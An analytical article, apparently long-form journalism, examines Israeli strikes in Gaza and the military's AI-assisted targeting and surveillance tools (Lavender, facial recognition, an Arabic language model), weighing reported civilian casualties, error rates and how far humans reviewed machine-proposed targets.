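Reporting on other strikes suggests which of the two estimates is more likely. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 Magazine investigation, drew on interviews with six intelligence officers. Sources said the army had on several occasions authorised killing more than 100 civilians to assassinate one battalion or brigade commander (passage reproduced in the AI Incident Database). Biari commanded a battalion, but the example they gave was the strike of 2 December 2023 targeting Wisam Farhat of the Shuja'iya battalion. "We knew that we would kill over 100 civilians," one source said of that strike (quoted in Dawn).

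In December 2024 The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* supported much of this. Its reporters found that senior commanders had approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger more than 100 noncombatants. The military had also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day. The newspaper verified the orders with officers who knew their content. Two news organisations had now reported approvals on this scale, although "endanger" is weaker than "kill" because some people at risk survive.

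The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute when it premiered in Venice in September 2026. Its directors, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors argued that the military knew in advance how many people each strike was likely to kill, and that the killing was intentional. They also said they had already published some of the testimony in +972 Magazine and elsewhere. The film is therefore not a fully independent confirmation of Abraham's earlier articles.

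The claim that the military had approved 500 civilian deaths in a single strike drew the most attention. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) describes a scene in which an anonymous interviewee explains a computer map on which staff could select a building and see how many people an attack might harm. The military called the claim "completely false" and said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza in which it expected to kill 500 civilians or anything near that number. The public evidence for the 500 figure is thin, though the evidence for approvals above 100 civilian deaths is considerably better.

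On 1 October 2026 the military published a seven-point reply, which Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quoted in full:

1. Its directives distinguish militants from civilians and forbid deliberate attacks on civilians.
2. It never approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians or close to it.
3. AI has never independently selected targets.
4. No directive gave automatic approval for a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.
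5. Lavender is a database to assist analysts, and not a list of approved targets.
6. An evacuation warning does not permit strikes that disregard the civilians who remain.
7. The military assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended civilian harm, and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

None of these points rules out a commander approving a single strike expected to kill more than 100 people. The second concerns a much higher number, and the fourth concerns automatic approval. Both are consistent with a commander having considered the Biari strike individually and accepted 100 expected deaths.

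The military also objected that the interviewees saw only the early intelligence work and were guessing about the rest. This is a fair objection to anyone who saw an initial estimate and assumed it had become the final one, but it does not fit all the testimony. The directors describe an officer who listened to families in their homes and then gave the clearance to bomb them. Neither the official who spoke to i24NEWS nor Colonel A had seen the full film, and the military blamed the filmmakers for refusing to give it a copy.

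### Approvals in the tens and a toll of 149

A senior officer told Ynet that approvals allow for tens of civilian deaths at most. At least 149 people died in this strike. The two statements could be reconciled in several ways.

The simplest explanation is that planners expected tens of deaths and were wrong. They might have counted the people in the buildings they meant to hit but not those in buildings that fell when the tunnels gave way. This fits Conricus's remark that the military did not intend the ground to collapse. It would mean that the estimate omitted a foreseeable danger.

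The figure may also have changed during planning. The official told i24NEWS that an analyst's high early estimate can fall when planners narrow the target, change the weapon or timing, or receive new evacuation data. Two officers could therefore honestly remember very different numbers for the same strike. In Biari's case, planners had only an approximate location, which left little room to narrow the target, but they could have assumed that most residents had gone south.

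Confusion over the rules could explain some of the gap. The official said the interviewee in *NAZA* had probably mistaken an authorisation threshold, above which a more senior commander must sign off, for permission to kill that many people. The Jerusalem Post likewise reported that the military never intends its formulas for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official to make approval automatic. If so, "tens" might describe what commanders usually approve, while the most senior commanders decide the rarer, larger cases. The New York Times reported only "a few occasions" above 100, all involving Hamas leaders, and the strike on Biari could well be one of them.

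Disagreement over who was a civilian cannot explain much. The current Airwars total includes 85 children. If the March 2025 summary's count of 22 women still holds, the total includes 107 women and children.

The most likely explanations are an underestimate and an exceptional approval, which would be different failures. Determining which one happened would require knowing the number that the commander saw.

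### The investigation

Investigators could obtain that number. In April 2025, almost 18 months after the Biari strike, the military told Frenkel and Odenheimer that it was investigating the strike and would give no further information until it had finished. The General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism (FFAM) collects the facts about exceptional incidents for Israel's military prosecutors, who decide whether to open a criminal case.

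In August 2026 the prosecutors announced five decisions from about 150 completed FFAM reviews, but they do not appear to have published a decision on the Biari strike. It is therefore hard to test in this case the military's promise that independent bodies investigate suspected violations, which the IDF repeated in its first reply to *NAZA*. A useful decision would state how much civilian harm planners expected, whether that estimate allowed for the tunnels collapsing, and the size of the area where they thought Biari was.

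## Facial recognition, the Arabic language model and Lavender

Intelligence officers already knew Biari's name and allegiance, but for most people in Gaza they first had to work out one or the other. They used facial recognition and Lavender to do this, and an Arabic language model to query a store of messages, calls and images far too large to go through themselves.

### Facial recognition at the checkpoints

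After 7 October the military put cameras at temporary checkpoints between northern and southern Gaza that sent high-resolution images to a matching program. One officer told The New York Times in March 2024 that the goal was a "hit list" of people who had taken part in the attack, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. The checkpoints also supplied new faces for the facial recognition database.

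A facial recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. It scores the similarity between a new face and every face in the database, and reports a match when a score passes a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more strangers who look like them. Bad light, an odd angle or a covered face lowers the score of a correct pair, so an operator who still wants to find that person has to lower the threshold and accept more false matches.

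False matches add up quickly when a program checks a crowd. Suppose the database holds 10,000 faces and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. An innocent passer-by then has about a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. If 100,000 innocent people walk past, about 1,000 will set off alarms. If 200 wanted people also walk past and the program recognises 180, about 85 per cent of the alarms will be false. These numbers are invented, and Israel has not published the real ones.

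The programme began as a search for hostages and then widened to anyone with ties to armed groups. Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* summarises the Times's findings on the programme's two suppliers. Corsight, a Tel Aviv company, promised to recognise people with less than half of the face showing. A Unit 8200 officer found that its software often struggled with grainy images and with obscured or injured faces. Officers therefore also uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos, the consumer app, and used it to find them in surveillance images. One officer said Google did better with partly hidden faces, but the military kept using Corsight because it could customise the software.

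Frenkel and Odenheimer reported in 2025 that errors with obscured faces had led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. The best-known arrest was of the poet Mosab Abu Toha, who was trying to reach Egypt with his family. Soldiers had positioned their vehicles to make people walk almost in single file, and told them to turn and face the tanks. Abu Toha thought an informer was picking people out. Soldiers took him away handcuffed and blindfolded, and he says they beat and interrogated him for two days. They released him without charge and, by his account, called the arrest a "mistake."

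The facial recognition program had apparently matched the right man in Abu Toha's case, though summaries often treat the case as a failure of facial recognition. Sheera Frenkel, who reported the story, explained in Marketplace's *Facial recognition part of Israel’s arsenal in Gaza war* (2024) that the mistake was in the intelligence. Nothing tied Abu Toha to Hamas except a single interrogation in which his name had come up.

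A soldier can catch a false match by comparing the two photographs or checking an identity card. Neither check would have helped Abu Toha, because someone would have had to go back to the interrogation and ask how good the evidence was. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that these systems can establish who a person is but not whether the law protects that person from attack.

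Google said that Photos groups similar faces and "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs." That is accurate, but the officers already had the names and needed only the grouping. Google's terms forbid using Photos for activities that cause people serious and immediate harm. In The Intercept's *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024), the company's spokesman declined to say how a hit list fitted those terms.

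An error could do far more harm away from the checkpoints. A soldier told The Washington Post, in the investigation that the NZ Herald republished, that the military obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes and matched them to pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members before an attack.

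### An Arabic model trained on intercepted calls

A language model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, so it is best at the kind of language that people write down a lot. Most published Arabic is in a formal standard that few people speak at home. For example, "What do you want?" is *madha turid* in the standard and *shu biddak* in much Palestinian speech. Dialects also have no fixed spelling, and ordinary conversations in them are hard to find online.

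Unit 8200 had decades of intercepted messages and calls. One source told +972 Magazine, for its March 2025 investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, that the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from surveillance of Palestinians. A security source described even calls with no intelligence value, such as someone telling a friend they are waiting outside the school, as "gold" for training.

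The officers then built a chatbot that answers questions in Arabic and linked it to databases of images and videos. When Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in September 2024, the officers used it to gauge the reaction in the Arabic-speaking world, the Times reported. The unit had trained the model on Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic, according to The Jerusalem Post. +972 found that the model was still in training in late 2024 and could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The Times' account suggests officers were using it before training ended.

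The chatbot missed some slang and sometimes returned pictures of pipes when an analyst had asked for guns. A missed slang word is harder to notice than a wrong picture because the answer still reads well, and only someone who knows the dialect and checks the original can correct it. The Times reported that officers with that knowledge reviewed the chatbot's work. But the unit had cut Arabic specialists before the war, and +972's sources said commanders in the West Bank could now read intercepted material in Hebrew without going through the unit's language centres.

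Older tools had similar trouble. Hamas operatives often used *batikh* (watermelon) as a code word for a bomb, and one system could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. The Post also reported that, in an internal audit, some of the Arabic-processing systems failed to interpret important slang.

No published account links a wrong answer from the chatbot to a particular death. The reported harm from the unit's smaller language models is mostly arrests in the West Bank, where the military uses them to find people who express anger at the occupation or use words that suggest "troublemaking." Several sources said that vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months without charge or trial and can be extended. They considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy. A better model would not solve that problem, because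 it could give a commander more suspects.

The privacy objection would apply even if the tools made no errors. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 that the data came from people "who are not suspected of any crime" and would train a tool that might later cast suspicion on them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has ratified, forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, and the UN committee that interprets it requires any interference to be necessary and proportionate. Unit 8200 could fairly say that it had no other source of spoken Arabic on this scale, but that does not justify collecting millions of calls from people nobody suspected. The military declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals follow a rigorous process whenever they use such tools.

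### How Lavender scored people

Lavender started from a list of confirmed Hamas members and searched for other people who resembled them. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could appearing in Hamas files or often changing phones and addresses. Officers set a cutoff score and treated anyone above it as a possible target.

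Human Rights Watch (2024) found a technical description of a tool "for finding new terrorists" in a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, which suits an army that has a list of confirmed members of an armed group but no list of confirmed non-members. The software learns what distinguishes the known members from everyone else, even though the rest of the population includes members who haven't been identified yet.

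In the textbook version, the known members are a random sample of all members and make up a share *c* of them. For a person with characteristics *x*:

P(on the list | *x*) = *c* × P(member | *x*)

The software can estimate the left-hand side from its data, and dividing by *c* gives the chance that the person is a member. If 30 per cent of people with certain characteristics are on the list, and the list covers half of all members, each of those people has a 60 per cent chance of being a member. If analysts wrongly think the list covers only a third of members, they will put that chance at 90 per cent. Israel has not disclosed which version it used or how it checked the result.

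The random-sample assumption is doubtful in any case, because an intelligence service finds some kinds of members more easily than others. War also changes what the signals mean. After the evacuation order of 13 October, many civilians changed address because the military had told them to.

Officers could also widen the definition of a member. Andersin cites sources who said that the threshold for classifying someone as a "Hamas operative" was lowered, and that Lavender marked police and civil defence workers as a result. Human Rights Watch objected that Israeli authorities already define terrorist groups broadly, and that software trained on such definitions will repeat them. The laws of war instead require a presumption that a person is a civilian.

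### A 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names

Abraham reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One source described that number as a peak, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. The army had checked a sample and knew that about 10 per cent of the names were errors. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked.

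This assumes that the sample was typical of the whole list, that the threshold stayed the same afterwards, and that the checkers themselves were right. Small changes to these assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Share wrong | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 per cent rate holds for the whole list | 10% | 3,700 |
| The army sampled 400 names, allowing for chance (95 per cent interval) | 7–13% | 2,600–4,800 |
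| One in ten of the names that passed the check was really a civilian, such as a civil defence worker | 19% | 7,000 |

The last two rows are illustrations. None of these figures is a death toll, since the military did not attack everyone on the list.

A 10 per cent error rate among the people marked is also different from marking 10 per cent of civilians. In a population of about 2.2 million, 3,700 people are less than 0.2 per cent. Lavender could therefore correctly leave nearly every civilian unmarked and still list thousands of them as possible targets.

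Some errors arose after the scoring. The military tracked people through their phones, and a tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered a place such as the family home. An intelligence officer known as B. said that a target might have given the phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that the military would then bomb that person at home with his family. In testimony reproduced by Common Dreams, B. said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. If so, the 10 per cent rate may leave out a large source of error, depending on whether the checkers looked at who was holding the phone.

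### Whether a human decides

The IDF denies much of this description. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. That denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation by Unit 8200's own head of AI, and three people familiar with the systems described the scores to the Post. Lavender could also be a database and still contain such scores.

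The IDF's published rules (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, set out the usual sequence of analyst, intelligence officer and operational commander. Under these rules, the analyst must examine the evidence independently, and no one may rely on Lavender alone.

Intelligence officers said that practice in the first weeks of the war was quite different. One told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and that people in his position were often a "rubber stamp." The Post's sources gave a wider range, from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. Another said that sometimes the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The military's document sets out what officers must do but gives no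 figures for how often they did it, so it is weak evidence against testimony that they skipped steps, particularly when sources in two separate investigations gave much the same account.

That kind of check can catch the mistake when Lavender marks a woman, but not when it marks a male police officer or a man who has borrowed a phone. To find those errors, an analyst would have to look at why the score was high.

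The target centre may have had time for longer checks. It had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any moment and each spent an hour on a name, they could have checked all 37,000 names in a little over 15 days. In practice it would have taken longer, because they also had buildings to vet and not all of them were analysts. But the calculation suggests that the checks were short mainly because commanders wanted targets quickly. One source told The Guardian that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets.

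The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, made a similar calculation for military lawyers. Israel said it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. With perhaps ten lawyers on duty, each would have had about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, and that such review is a best practice when there is time. This is a good answer on the law, but it conflicts with the reassurance from RUSI, a British defence think tank, that Israeli lawyers must sign off on every target.

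Elliott thinks the military is describing what the tools were designed for, while the intelligence officers are describing how people used them under pressure. That fits most of the evidence. It also fits the Post's account, in which reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander could not know when to be more sceptical.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published by +972 on 30 November 2026, that when officers approve targets in seconds and by the thousand, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed or why. This argument is convincing for the junior operatives whom Lavender marked, but much less so for a known commander like Biari, because officers had discussed that strike beforehand.

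Fast approval does not make the software responsible for the strikes. Human Rights Watch accepts that people make the decision to attack and that these tools are not autonomous weapons. People also chose the threshold, the length of the checks and the rule about corroboration. But human approval is a poor safeguard if the person lacks the time or information to reject a target. The most useful evidence would be how often analysts rejected Lavender's suggestions. Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent machine-proposed targets back, but no one has published a rate.

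### Whether the tools can reduce civilian harm

The military told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. The tools could plausibly do this. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, the intelligence expert Matías Rott gave the example of a building with another building on one side and open ground on the other. Software that models the surroundings can help planners choose a weapon and a direction of attack that spare the second building. Better cross-referencing could also clear someone a hurried analyst would have marked. One intelligence officer had more trust in the machine than in colleagues who were grieving after 7 October.

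The benefit of these tools depends on their data. A soldier told the Post that, for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts estimated how many people were present by counting phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided by the number who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. This method could miss people, because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and young children do not carry phones. If all 1,000 residents of a district were at home but only 200 phones were on, the result would be 20 per cent and the light would be green. The soldier thought ringing residents would have been more accurate, though much slower.

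Comparing predicted and actual civilian deaths would show whether such estimates were accurate. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, lists the lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about how Israel used these tools. The military says it assesses results, but it has not published this comparison.

Total civilian deaths can rise even when each strike kills fewer civilians on average, if the number of strikes grows fast enough. For example, if the average falls from four deaths to two but the same tools allow 300 strikes instead of 100, total deaths rise from 400 to 600. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts could add about 50 targets in Gaza a year to the target bank before the Gospel, and that the system then produced 100 a day.
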